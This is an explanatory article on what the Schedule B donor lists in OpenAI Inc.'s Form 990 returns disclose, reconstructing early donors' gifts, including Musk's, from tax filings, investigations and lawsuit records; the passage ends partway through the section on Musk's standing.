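# Schedule B in OpenAI Inc.'s Form 990 returns: what the filings show about its early donors

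## What Schedule B records and what the public may see

The maker of ChatGPT grew out of OpenAI Inc., an American nonprofit. According to Wikipedia, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others founded it in December 2015. Its launch announcement named nine backers: Musk, Altman and Brockman; the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel; and three organisations, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to the announcement, they had together committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Far less money arrived. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 reports about $133 million in total contributions from 2016 through 2020.

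How much of that each backer gave is disputed, mostly because of Musk. He left the board in February 2018 and later sued OpenAI, and claims about his giving have ranged from $38 million to about $100 million. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI leaves it in control of the for-profit company, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) ranks it as the largest nonprofit in the United States.

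Most US tax-exempt organisations file an annual information return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone can read most of it. Schedule B is the attachment that lists large contributors. The IRS receives the complete list of OpenAI's large donors, but the public copy omits the protected donor details.

### What goes on the schedule

Part I of Schedule B lists each large contributor in a numbered row. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), the charity enters the contributor's name, address and ZIP code, the total given during the tax year, and the type of contribution. "Person" means cash that came directly from the contributor, whether by cheque, card or wire transfer. "Payroll" covers employees' gifts that an employer forwarded, and "Noncash" covers property. A charity may write "anonymous" only if it does not know who the donor is.

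Part II describes donated property and gives its fair market value, or an estimate, and the date the charity received it. The charity values listed shares at the average of their highest and lowest prices on that date. If it sells them immediately, it reports the net proceeds plus the broker's fees, and the gift still counts as property. Part III covers social clubs and fraternal societies, so it does not apply to OpenAI.

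Each row in Part I is an annual total. A donor who wired $1.25 million every quarter would appear once, at $5 million, without the dates of the transfers. The year in which a pledge appears depends on the charity's accounting method, which must be the same on Schedule B as on the rest of the return. OpenAI's 2018 return, as republished in the data site Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, counts a $20 million pledge from 2017 in 2018, when the money came in, so the 2018 schedule is the place to look for that donor.

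Under the general rule, Schedule B lists only contributors who gave $5,000 or more in the year. The charity may disregard separate gifts of less than $1,000 when it adds up a contributor's total. Under a special rule, charities that draw at least a third of their support from the public need list only contributors who gave more than $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions, whichever is greater. In the IRS's example, a charity that received $700,000 in contributions has a threshold of $14,000 and can leave out someone who gave $11,000.

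These thresholds applied throughout OpenAI's early years. The IRS's *Schedule of Contributors* (2018) and *Schedule of Contributors* (2019) contain both rules and the same $700,000 example. The regulation behind the form, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Returns by exempt organizations* (2018), contains the same $5,000 and 2% figures and covers tax years from 1970 onwards, including 2016 and 2017.

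Under the special rule, OpenAI's threshold for listing a donor in 2018 would be about $998,000, which is 2% of the $49.9 million it reported in contributions. OpenAI could very probably use the rule, because its 2020 return reports public support of 69.1% and a new charity of this type can claim the rule during its first five years. If it used the rule, a person who gave $900,000 in 2018 would be missing even from the complete schedule in the IRS's files.

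In 2018 the IRS stopped requiring donors' names from many other exempt organisations, such as social clubs and advocacy groups. *NYS Charities Bureau clarifies Form 990 Schedule B is required* (2019) describes how a federal court in Montana threw out that change in July 2019 because the IRS had skipped public notice and comment. The Treasury reinstated the change by formal regulation in 2020. OpenAI had to report names throughout because it falls under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, the section for charities, where the requirement never changed.

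### What a charity may withhold

The US Code's *Publicity of information required from certain exempt organizations and certain trusts* (2018) does not authorize the IRS to disclose the name or address of a public charity's contributor. It does not require the charity to disclose them, but does not forbid it either, so OpenAI could publish its own donor list.

Under the IRS's instructions, everything on the schedule apart from names and addresses is open to inspection, including the size of each gift and the description of any property, "unless it clearly identifies the contributor". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicity of information on certain information returns* applies a similar test to the copies that the IRS itself releases, making amounts public unless their disclosure "can reasonably be expected to identify any contributor". These exceptions could matter a good deal for OpenAI,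 which had a handful of famous backers. If one of them had mentioned a figure in an interview, a matching amount on the schedule would effectively identify that donor.

Private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company, must disclose their contributors' names. They file Form 990-PF, and its Schedule B is fully public. If OpenAI had been a private foundation, anyone could have looked up what Musk gave. Political organisations under section 527 of the tax code must also name their contributors. For other charities, contributors' names are public if the charity included them in its original application for tax exemption, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

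### Where the public copies come from

Federal law requires a charity such as OpenAI to show its annual return to anyone who visits its main office during business hours. It must also supply copies for no more than a reasonable copying and postage fee, immediately for requests made in person and within 30 days for written ones. Read literally, the rule should make this the most informative public copy, with Schedule B attached, names and addresses removed, and most amounts left in. But the duty lasts only three years from the filing deadline. OpenAI signed its 2018 return on November 15, 2019 and its 2020 return on November 15, 2021, so nobody can now compel it to hand over the returns for its first five years. The duty to supply copies also ends if the charity has made the documents widely available, for instance online.

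Most people use copies of the returns that originally came from the IRS. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, part of the news organisation's Nonprofit Explorer database, draws on the agency's releases of scanned returns and machine-readable files. The IRS removes more than donors' names from these copies, and ProPublica cannot restore the missing information. In a copy of OpenAI's 2020 return that appears to come from the electronic release, OpenAI answers "Yes" when asked whether it must complete Schedule B, and the schedule follows. The first contributor's name and amount are both given as "RESTRICTED", and the other rows are empty. That single row may be a placeholder, so it is not good evidence that OpenAI had only one large donor that year.

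This is stricter than the general rule on amounts seems to require. The IRS may be relying on the exception for figures that would identify someone, or it may blank every charity's entries because checking each figure by hand would be slow. Either way, readers of the electronic copy cannot see the column that would let them match a gift to a donor. They can still see Schedule M, a separate attachment that reports non-cash gifts by type and value without donors' names.

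The other main source is California's charity registry, run by the state's attorney general. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation but works in California, where it registered (OpenAI, 2017) and so had to file an annual report and a copy of its Form 990. Until 2021 the state required the complete Schedule B, including donors' names, but a state regulation kept the donor information confidential. A copy from the registry should therefore contain no donor details. The attorney general may well hold complete schedules for OpenAI's first years that the public cannot see.

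A Freedom of Information Act request is unlikely to overcome these limits. The journalist Kyle Wiggers filed one on a related subject, OpenAI's lobbying expenses, and the IRS rejected it, citing the confidentiality of tax return information (Wiggers, 2024, *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*). In reply to an earlier request, the agency had pointed to Form 4506-A, its ordinary form for ordering a public copy, which omits the donors.

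### The Bonta ruling

California's demand for complete schedules ended on July 1, 2021, when the US Supreme Court decided Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta. The plaintiffs were the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the conservative Koch network, and the Thomas More Law Center, a Christian legal group. The court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for every charity in the state.

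The case for donor privacy rests on freedom of association. In NAACP v. Alabama in 1958, the court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because exposed members faced reprisals. The charities in Bonta brought evidence that they and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and violence. California's promise of confidentiality did little to help its case, because its registry had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential schedules online. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, also found the state's demand broader than its purpose justified. California collected schedules from tens of thousands of charities a year but hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it could have asked for a particular charity's schedule when it had a reason to.

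Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the court had struck down the rule for everyone on evidence about a few. Many donors are happy to be known, and some charities put donors' names on buildings. She also wrote that a list of large donors can help regulators spot self-dealing or gifts of property at inflated values. The IRS's policy gives some support to both sides. When it stopped collecting donors' names from other exempt organisations, it concluded that it did not need them to carry out its duties, the Journal of Accountancy reports. But it still collects names from charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Final Regs on Exempt Organization Donor Disclosures* describes the purpose of the returns as helping to ensure that the organisations comply with tax law.

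OpenAI is an awkward case for the privacy argument because its main backers let it announce their names on the first day, though they kept private how much each of them then paid. Bonta left the federal filing duty and the federal limits on disclosure unchanged, since the dispute concerned a state's right to collect donors' names in confidence.

### When the money passes through someone else

Even a complete Schedule B might not name the person whose money was donated. It would name a hypothetical donor, Dana Reed, who wired OpenAI $5 million from a personal account. OpenAI would enter "Dana Reed, $5,000,000" and tick "Person".

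Suppose instead that Reed uses a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that makes grants on the donor's advice. Reed puts $5 million into an account at Harbor Charitable, a sponsor that is also fictional, and the next year recommends that Harbor grant the money to OpenAI, which it does. The money belongs to Harbor by then. Sponsors report on Form 990 whether they have told donors in writing that the fund's assets are the sponsor's property, under its "exclusive legal control". Since the IRS counts exempt organisations as contributors, OpenAI's row would read "Harbor Charitable, $5,000,000".

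The instructions have no separate rule for donor-advised funds, and there is some room for argument about whether to list Reed or Harbor. They mention that contributions may come "directly or indirectly". The regulation also requires a charity to report only the contributors it knows of, and gives the example of an employer who forwards payroll gifts. The charity lists the employer unless it knows that a particular employee gave enough to be listed. OpenAI might likewise know that Harbor's money came from Reed. But an employee's payroll gift comes out of the employee's own wages, whereas Reed gave up ownership of the $5 million when it went into the fund, which suggests that Harbor is the contributor to list.

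An ordinary charity can also act as an intermediary. If Reed gives $5 million to a research charity that then decides to make a grant to OpenAI, the research charity is the contributor. If the charity passes on a cheque that Reed meant for OpenAI, the word "indirectly" suggests that Reed should be listed. An outsider who saw only the two payments could not easily tell these cases apart.

Part I also lists each contributor's total for the year. If another of Harbor's clients recommended a $3 million grant to OpenAI in the same year, the two grants would appear as a single $8 million row.

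The intermediary's own filings show only part of the money's path. A public charity that gives a US organisation more than $5,000 must list the grant on Schedule I of its Form 990, which is public, so anyone could find Harbor's $5 million grant to OpenAI. But Reed's gift to Harbor would be listed on Harbor's Schedule B, with the same redaction. If Reed had paid Harbor through a private foundation, the foundation's public return would name Harbor as the recipient and wouldn't mention OpenAI. Some of Musk's money also went through intermediaries, so even an unredacted Schedule B might name a fund or charity instead of him for those gifts.

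## What OpenAI's returns show, year by year

The public copies of Schedule B do not identify OpenAI's donors, but other parts of its returns help narrow down who could have given what. The simplest figure is total contributions per year, which ProPublica lists for every year from 2016. Of the money contributed through 2021, 98% arrived in the first four years.

| Tax year | Contributions | Special-rule threshold | Schedule B in the public copy |
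|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $275,693 | Attached, all names and amounts restricted |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $664,571 | No copy with amounts known |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $998,356 | No copy with amounts known |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $671,600 | No copy with amounts known |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $53,229 | Attached, all names and amounts restricted |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $5,000 | Not required |
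| Total | $133,175,516 | | |

The nonprofit then raised $1,611 in 2022, $5,023,159 in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024.

By 2020 OpenAI had another way to raise money. Its 2020 return describes OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit, as a means to increase investment in computing and staff.

Total revenue is a poor measure of contributions. In 2019 it was $31,932,729, about $1.6 million less than contributions, because OpenAI also reported $1 million in rental income and negative $2.6 million in other revenue. The 2019 contributions figure ends in four zeros, which suggests that OpenAI received a few large cash gifts in round sums and little donated property.

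### Schedule B in each copy

No public copy that lists the amounts has turned up for any year. In the 2016 data that Siviq republishes from the IRS, Schedule B is attached and has one contributor entry. Its eight fields, which cover the name, address, row number and total given, all read "RESTRICTED". Siviq's 2020 data have the same eight fields, also all marked "RESTRICTED".

The schedules for 2017, 2018 and 2019 are probably blank too, judging from the years on either side. OpenAI certainly had to file one for 2018, when a single pledge brought in $20 million. It almost certainly had to for 2017 and 2019 as well, since it would have needed at least 50 donors each year for none to give more than 2% of the total. In 2021 it received less than $5,000 in total contributions, so no donor could have reached the minimum for listing.

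### What the special rule would leave out

The thresholds in the table apply only if OpenAI used the 2% special rule. It ticked the boxes needed to qualify in 2016, 2018 and 2020, but the released data for 2016 and 2020 have no field showing which rule it chose.

If OpenAI did use the special rule, the complete schedules in the IRS's files could have sizeable gaps. Someone who gave $600,000 in each of 2017, 2018 and 2019, or $1.8 million in total, would not be listed for any of those years. A donor who gave $50,000 a year would be missing from all five schedules from 2016 to 2020.

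Two gifts that appear elsewhere in the returns would also fall below the threshold. The first, a 2018 gift of intellectual property worth $600,000, would do so unless its donor gave about $400,000 more that year. The second, $51,337 of computing services in 2020, is less than $2,000 below that year's threshold. Gifts of this size matter little to the dispute over Musk, where the claims differ by tens of millions of dollars.

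### The 2016 arithmetic

Schedule M lists one non-cash gift in 2016. OpenAI valued it at $3,784,637 and gave the method of valuation as "Loan Balance". The year's other contributions total exactly $10,000,000.

Schedule L, which covers dealings with insiders, explains the odd figure. It lists a $3,750,000 loan from Sam Altman for OpenAI's operations. OpenAI's expenses for the year include $34,637 in interest, and the two amounts add up to the value of the gift. The balance sheet shows no loan at the end of 2016, so Altman evidently forgave the debt and interest, and OpenAI recorded the total as a donation.

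Schedule A of the return also contains a clue about the other $10 million. Charities use this schedule to show that enough of their money comes from the public. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over a period of up to five years. The charity reports the total above that cap, for all such donors combined, as a single figure. Gifts from governments and publicly supported charities count in full.

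In 2016 OpenAI's total support was $13,784,681, consisting of contributions and $44 of investment income. The cap was therefore $275,694. Subtracting that from the $3,784,637 gift gives $3,508,943, which matches the excess OpenAI reported.

So none of the remaining $10 million counted as excess. It may have come from one or more publicly supported charities. Otherwise, at least 37 private donors each gave no more than $275,694 and their gifts happened to total a round $10 million, which is hard to believe. The source could be a charity that makes grants from donor-advised funds, in which case someone else may have supplied the money.

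OpenAI very probably had at least two contributors above the threshold in 2016, which is another reason to think the single row in the public data for its redacted Schedule B is a placeholder.

### The same test over five years

The 2020 return applies the public support test to everything OpenAI raised from 2016 through 2020. Total support had grown to $133,339,759, so the cap was $2,666,795. OpenAI reported an excess of $41,040,826.

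These two numbers limit how much any one private donor could have given. A donor who accounted for the entire excess would have given the excess plus the cap, or about $43.7 million. The forgiven loan from 2016 accounts for about $1.1 million of the excess, so any other donor could have given at most about $42.6 million.

The previous year's figures suggest how many private donors were above the cap. OpenAI's public support percentage for 2019 was 68.39%, which implies an excess of about $41.2 million and a cap of about $2.61 million. Adding 2020 to the calculation raised the cap by about $55,000 and lowered the excess by about $165,000, three times as much. This would happen if three private donors were above the cap and none of them gave anything in 2020, or if four were above it and one of them gave roughly $50,000 that year.

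Three such donors would have given about $49 million in total. The other $84 million would then have come from publicly supported charities and from private donors who each gave less than $2.7 million. Without the charities, it would have taken at least 32 of those smaller donors to give that much, so a large part of OpenAI's early money probably reached it through other charities.

All of this depends on OpenAI having classified its donors correctly, which outsiders cannot check. The $42.6 million limit also covers only gifts that count as coming from a private donor. It cannot be used to determine how much Musk gave, because a grant from a donor-advised fund at a public charity would normally not count toward it.

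### The 2018 gifts and the $20 million pledge

OpenAI's best year for donations was 2018, and its return contains the most varied set of non-cash gifts. Schedule M, as republished by Siviq, lists three:

- $5,005,426 of publicly traded securities
- $600,000 of intellectual property
- $14,105 of other property

The securities and the intellectual property were each a single contribution, which OpenAI valued at fair market value. It looks from the securities figure as if the donor meant to give $5 million in shares and their price moved slightly before the transfer. OpenAI held no publicly traded securities at the end of the year, so it had sold them by then. The intellectual property is harder to identify because the schedule gives only its type and value.

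The three gifts were worth $5,619,531 in total, and the other contributions, about $44.3 million, were in cash. That cash included the $20 million pledged in 2017. In *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, the Schedule O attached to the 2018 return, OpenAI explains that it reported the gift on that return because the money arrived in 2018, but counted it in 2017 in its audited accounts. OpenAI doesn't name the donor in the note.

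The difference arises because OpenAI recorded promised donations at different times in its audited accounts and its tax return. In the accounts, it counted an unconditional promise as income when the donor made it, as accountants generally do, because the charity can then expect the money. On the tax return, it counted the money only when the donor paid, even though it had ticked the box for accrual accounting, which normally records income when a charity earns it or receives a promise.

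Audited revenue for 2018 was $29,968,631, and adding the $20 million pledge gives the $49,968,631 on the return. Moving the pledge back to 2017 would put contributions at about $53.2 million that year and $29.9 million in 2018. That would make 2017 the peak year without changing the two-year total. Adding the 2017 figure from the audited accounts to the 2018 figure from the return counts the $20 million twice.

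Besides the mismatch over the pledge, OpenAI subtracted $3,377,072 from its net assets in 2018 to bring the return into line with the audited accounts. Schedule O doesn't explain the adjustment, so the audited figure for 2017 contributions may differ a little from $53.2 million.

OpenAI may also have received some of the 2019 total before that year. At the end of 2018 it held $15,339,251 in deferred revenue, which is money a charity has received but not yet counted as income. A year later its liabilities had fallen to $267,941. The deferred money could have been early payments on gifts that OpenAI counted in 2019, or it could have been unrelated to donations.

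OpenAI began 2018 owing $3,006,575 to officers, directors or other insiders and ended the year owing them nothing. It probably repaid the loan. A forgiven loan was reported on Schedule M in 2016, but none of the 2018 gifts matches this loan.

### Donated rent and services

Form 990 excludes "donated services and use of facilities" from contributions and all other revenue, and lists them on a separate line in the section that explains changes in net assets. On Schedule D, which reconciles a charity's audited accounts with its return, the charity subtracts such help if the accounts included it as revenue. Schedule A counts free services and facilities only if a government provides them, and OpenAI reported none.

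Suppose Dana Reed, the hypothetical donor from the previous section, owns an office building and lets OpenAI use it for a year without charging the usual $1 million rent. OpenAI is $1 million better off, but the contributions it reports do not rise. If Reed instead gives OpenAI $1 million in cash and OpenAI spends it on rent, the full amount counts as a contribution. The treatment is less clear if OpenAI rents from someone else and Reed pays the landlord directly. That payment looks more like an ordinary gift because it covers a bill that OpenAI owed, but OpenAI might not have recorded it that way. Reed could then count the $1 million as a donation even though OpenAI did not report it as one.

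OpenAI's returns show little about such support. OpenAI left the line for donated services and facilities blank in 2020. In 2018, the $20 million pledge accounts for the whole difference between audited revenue and revenue on the return, so OpenAI made no net deduction for donated services. Either it received none worth recording, or it left them out of both the audited figures and the return.

If OpenAI received a large benefit that went unrecorded, it was most likely computing, since Amazon Web Services was one of the backers named at the launch. OpenAI spent $2,329,935 on cloud computing in 2016 and $30,574,302, or 59% of its spending, in 2018. Schedule M lists no computing gift in 2016, and in 2018 only the $14,105 of other property could be one. The contributions total does not include any larger discount or free service in those years.

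In 2020, though, OpenAI counted donated computing. Schedule M lists $51,337 of "Computing Services", and OpenAI reported the same amount in its expenses as its entire cloud bill for the year. The form's exclusion for services seems to cover such a gift, but OpenAI may have treated it as a donation of credits, which are closer to property. If it handled similar gifts differently in earlier years, the yearly totals are not quite comparable as measures of its backers' support.

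## How reporters and readers worked out who gave what

Since the public copies of Schedule B don't name donors, readers of OpenAI's returns looked for them elsewhere in the filings. One reader concluded in an online forum that Musk had given little or nothing before he left the board in 2018. The returns listed Musk only as a board member, and the reader could find only Sam Altman, Y Combinator Research and OpenAI LP contributing or lending money.

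Another participant replied that Musk's absence did not mean much, and quoted a press report about a 2016 gift. The Musk Foundation, Musk's private foundation, gave $10 million that year to YC.org, Y Combinator's charity, which passed $10 million on to OpenAI a few months later. The participant also noted that when OpenAI announced Musk's departure, it promised he would "continue to donate and advise the organization". The first reader then accepted that Musk had given a meaningful sum, but still doubted that he was the largest donor.

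Musk's absence from the public copy doesn't support the original inference, because the copy would look the same whether he had given nothing or $100 million. Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, whom OpenAI had announced as backers, are missing too.

Altman's name is visible only because he lent OpenAI money before he donated any. Schedule L lists insiders who make loans, but not directors who only donate. If Altman had donated his $3.75 million from the start, he would have been as hard to find as Musk. The other two names probably came from Schedule R, which covers a charity's related organisations and its dealings with them. The reader had found parties whose relationship with OpenAI had to be reported, rather than a list of donors.

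### The TechCrunch investigation

In May 2023 the journalist Mark Harris published a more thorough attempt on the technology news site TechCrunch. Many large donors are charities or foundations that have to publish their grants, so Harris could look for OpenAI in their filings.

Harris began with OpenAI's returns, which show total contributions of $133.2 million through 2021. He then looked for matching payments in the grant lists that private foundations and public charities file. He also used audited accounts OpenAI had filed with California's charity regulator. The notes to such accounts can describe large gifts or dealings with directors that appear on a tax form only as a single number. The audited accounts probably helped most with the later years, because OpenAI reported on its 2016 return that no independent accountant had audited its accounts, according to data from Siviq. Finally,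 he subtracted from the total the gifts he could assign to other donors.

The Tribune, an Indian newspaper that covered the investigation, describes the evidence as documents filed with the IRS and a state regulator, but does not name Schedule B among them. Harris evidently did not have a complete copy, since it would have named nearly every large contributor and made most of the investigation unnecessary.

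### What Harris could trace to Musk

The $10 million that went through YC.org is the best documented of Musk's gifts. According to the press report quoted in the forum, the Musk Foundation used YC.org because the IRS was still processing OpenAI's application for tax-exempt status. The foundation's grant made up most of YC.org's revenue that year, so YC.org had few other sources for a payment of that size. The amount also matches the $10 million that OpenAI received in 2016 on top of Altman's forgiven loan.

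The two charities also had leaders in common. *Yc Org*, a profile on the nonprofit data site Cause IQ, lists Altman as YC.org's chief executive and Chris Clark as its president and treasurer. Clark was OpenAI's chief operating officer and signed its 2018 return. A donor who wanted to support OpenAI could therefore give to YC.org with some confidence that the money would reach OpenAI.

Even so, Musk's name probably does not appear in the complete 2016 Schedule B. OpenAI seems to have treated YC.org as the contributor, because it counted the whole $10 million as public support, which fits a grant from YC.org but not one from a private foundation. The IRS's copy therefore most likely has one row for Altman and one for YC.org. Anyone who obtained that copy and searched it for Musk's name would repeat the forum reader's mistake.

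YC.org gave more the following year. Cause IQ lists a $16,028,500 grant to OpenAI for general support. The list is undated, but the accompanying description covers YC.org's 2017 projects, and YC.org filed shorter returns for the next two years. The grant would be 48% of OpenAI's 2017 contributions. Together, the two grants total about $26 million, nearly a fifth of everything OpenAI raised through 2021.

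The source of the second grant is much harder to identify. The 2016 grant has a matching payment from the Musk Foundation, but YC.org's other donors appear only on its own redacted Schedule B. The fact that Musk supplied the first $10 million does not show that he supplied all $26 million.

Harris assigned three more gifts to Musk:

- a further $5 million, which he considered likely to have come from Musk
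- Tesla vehicles worth $248,295
- vehicle upgrades worth $14,105

The upgrades match the "other" property on OpenAI's 2018 Schedule M. If Harris identified them correctly, the 2018 schedule lists no donated computing. The vehicles are not on the Schedule M for 2016, 2018 or 2020, and the 2019 contributions total is a round number, so OpenAI most likely received them in 2017.

The cars are linked to Musk because he runs Tesla, but the company or someone who had bought them could have given them instead. The two entries are worth only about $262,000 together, so it makes little difference who gave them.

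The four amounts add up to $15,262,400, which agrees with the roughly $15 million that The Tribune reports as traceable to Musk. About a third of that is the $5 million that Harris thought likely. On a stricter standard, the filings support little beyond the $10 million that passed through YC.org.

Harris also found money from a donor-advised fund at Fidelity but could not attribute it to anyone. It may have been Musk's, but it could equally have come from another founder or from someone with no public connection to OpenAI, so Harris was right to leave it out of the $15 million.

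### The other backers

The filings are just as uneven for OpenAI's other backers. Some left a clear record, but others named in the launch announcement cannot be found as donors.

| Backer | Trace in public filings |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Forgiven loan and interest, $3,784,637 |
| Reid Hoffman | Giving through the Aphorism Foundation |
| Open Philanthropy | Grantmaker's giving traced |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Grantmaker's giving traced, but not necessarily the original donors |
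| YC Research | No trace of a gift |
| Greg Brockman | No trace of a gift in OpenAI's returns |
| Jessica Livingston | No trace of a gift in OpenAI's returns |
| Peter Thiel | No trace of a gift in OpenAI's returns |

The $10 million in contributions to OpenAI for 2016 does not include Altman's loan, though the two are easy to confuse. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes OpenAI's application for tax-exempt status, which listed a $10 million loan from Altman among its assets. Schedule L of the 2016 return gives the loan's original amount as only $3.75 million. The application may have described a larger commitment that OpenAI did not fully draw on.

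Hoffman is easier to trace because he gave through a private foundation. Open Philanthropy and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation were not among the nine backers announced at the launch. Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaking organisation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, was on OpenAI's board by 2017. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds for many clients, so the original donor of a grant may be unknown, as with Fidelity.

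YC Research is the strangest case. The launch announcement named it as a funder, but it seems to have had no money to spare. It appears in the tax records as Open Research Lab. Cause IQ says that YC.org supported Y Combinator Research in 2017, and its list of grants shows $5,527,500 for Open Research Lab. Clark's pay provides a second link, since OpenAI's 2016 return lists $164,871 paid to him by a related organisation, and Open Research Lab reported paying him exactly that amount.

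ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc* shows that the lab spent about $20 million from 2016 through 2019 but took in only $10.6 million. Its debts exceeded its assets at the end of each of those years. YC.org's grant made up 93% of its contributions in 2017. The lab's summary figures do not list the grants it made, so it may have given OpenAI a small gift, but with these finances it is unlikely to have been a major donor.

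The same conclusion does not follow for Brockman, Livingston and Thiel. Brockman appears in the data from OpenAI's returns for 2016, 2018 and 2020 as an employee and director, and Livingston and Thiel do not appear. Harris's method works well for finding foundations but poorly for finding individuals, because someone who writes a personal cheque to a charity does not have to file anything that the public can read. Companies such as Amazon Web Services and Infosys do not publish a list of their grants with the IRS either.

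Based on OpenAI's public support figures, at most three individuals, companies or private foundations besides Altman gave more than about $2.7 million each directly. Hoffman's foundation may have been one of them. Gifts through donor-advised funds could also have exceeded that amount.

### The most Musk could have given

Harris could assign $75.8 million to donors other than Musk. Subtracting that from OpenAI's total contributions gives the most that Musk could have donated:

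$133.2 million − $75.8 million = $57.4 million

The result includes about $15 million that Harris had traced to Musk. Harris could not identify the donors of the remaining $42 million, who may have included Musk.

Musk could have given $57.4 million only if he supplied all of that remainder and Thiel, Livingston, Brockman, the two companies and any unknown donors gave nothing. The figure is a valid upper bound, since any gift from one of them would reduce Musk's share, but it is a poor estimate of what he actually gave.

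A later statement by OpenAI suggests that the untraced donors did give something. The company said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. If those figures are right, other donors gave at least $14 million more than Harris found, and Musk gave at most about $43 million. OpenAI made the statement while contesting Musk's lawsuit and had an interest in a low figure for him, but it also had the donor records that Harris lacked.

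Other assumptions could make the upper bound too low, most importantly the assumption that none of the $75.8 million originally came from Musk. If he supplied $5 million of YC.org's 2017 grant but the calculation counted the whole grant as someone else's, the correct upper bound would be $62.4 million. The Fidelity money has to stay out of the $75.8 million because nobody has shown that it came from a person other than Musk.

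The calculation must also count each gift only once. If a foundation gave $10 million to YC.org and YC.org sent the money to OpenAI, both payments would appear in public filings, but OpenAI would have received only $10 million. Adding both would make Musk's upper bound $10 million too low. The same error could arise from a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid, or from the $20 million pledge that appears in different years in OpenAI's audited accounts and its tax return.

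The contributions total may leave out some of Musk's help, such as free office space or rent that he paid directly to a landlord. One participant in the forum wondered whether he had put money into OpenAI LP instead. That is unlikely, because OpenAI set up the LP after he left the board, and he has since complained that he owns no part of OpenAI.

None of these problems could easily raise the limit to $100 million. For the limit on cash and property given to the nonprofit to be that high, Harris would have to have overstated the other donors' gifts by $42.6 million, more than half of what he found.

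### Musk's public figures

In a tweet on March 15, 2023, Musk described OpenAI as "a non-profit to which I donated ~$100M". Mollman (2023) reported the tweet the next day in the Fortune article *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. Its headline presented the $100 million donation as fact. About a week later Musk went further and said he had donated "the first $100 million", according to The Tribune.

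The returns contradict both versions. OpenAI raised $133.2 million through 2021, so a gift of $100 million would have left $33.2 million from everyone else. Harris traced more than twice that amount to other donors.

The claim about the first $100 million is even harder to defend. OpenAI received $96.9 million in contributions from 2016 through 2018, according to the 2018 return in Siviq's data. Total contributions did not pass $100 million until 2019, the year after Musk left the board. For the claim to be true, he would have had to be the only donor for those three years, which Altman's forgiven loan alone rules out.

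In a CNBC interview in May, Musk said he was not sure of the exact number but that it was "on the order of $50 million", half his earlier figure. The Tribune called the change strange, though Musk may have been guessing both times.

The new figure of $50 million is just under Harris's upper bound. If Musk gave that much, the donors Harris could not identify gave no more than $7.4 million between them. The new figure is also more than three times what Harris could trace to Musk, and at least $5 million more than OpenAI says it received from him.

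## What the Musk lawsuit disclosed about the donors

Musk first sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a broader one, Musk v. Altman, in federal court in August. He alleged that they had accepted his donations for a charity and then turned it into a profit-making business with Microsoft's help. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026.

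The lawsuit disclosed payment records that OpenAI's public tax returns leave out. According to these records, Musk gave about $38 million. The court filings also gave the exact size of another large gift, from Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve. With that number, readers can learn more from OpenAI's returns than anyone could in 2023.

### From $44 million to $38 million

Musk originally alleged that he had donated about $44 million in total. In March 2024, soon after he first sued, OpenAI said that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. OpenAI may have chosen "less than $45 million" to respond to Musk's number without confirming it, so its figure may not be independent of his.

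The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on January 15, 2026, gives a lower figure, treating it as undisputed that Musk gave approximately $38 million. That includes $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent from September 2016 to September 2020, and payments of $5 million per quarter in 2016 and 2017. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25.3 million, enough for five quarterly payments, whereas paying every quarter of those two years would have come to $40 million.

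Rent can't explain the $6 million gap between the two totals because the lower one already includes it. The Tesla vehicles and upgrades that Harris attributed to Musk were worth only about $262,000. The $5 million payment that Musk withheld in August 2017 would explain most of the gap if the higher total counts it, but that is only a guess.

The lower figure is more reliable, because Musk was seeking damages based on his contributions and had good reason to claim $44 million if he could prove it. OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims that he had pledged $1 billion, far more than either total.

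The rent money went to OpenAI through other organisations, so unlike free use of a building, it should be included in the contributions on OpenAI's returns. The 2020 return is consistent with this, since nine months of rent at the average rate would come to about $2.3 million, most of the $2.7 million that OpenAI raised that year. Musk made his last payment on September 14, 2020, and contributions fell to $3,066 the following year.

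### Whether Musk was legally the donor

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). He had given money to YC.org and to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which had then made the donations. By then the money belonged to them, and Musk had received tax benefits for giving it up. OpenAI concluded that he had no standing, or legal right, to sue over how it used the gifts.

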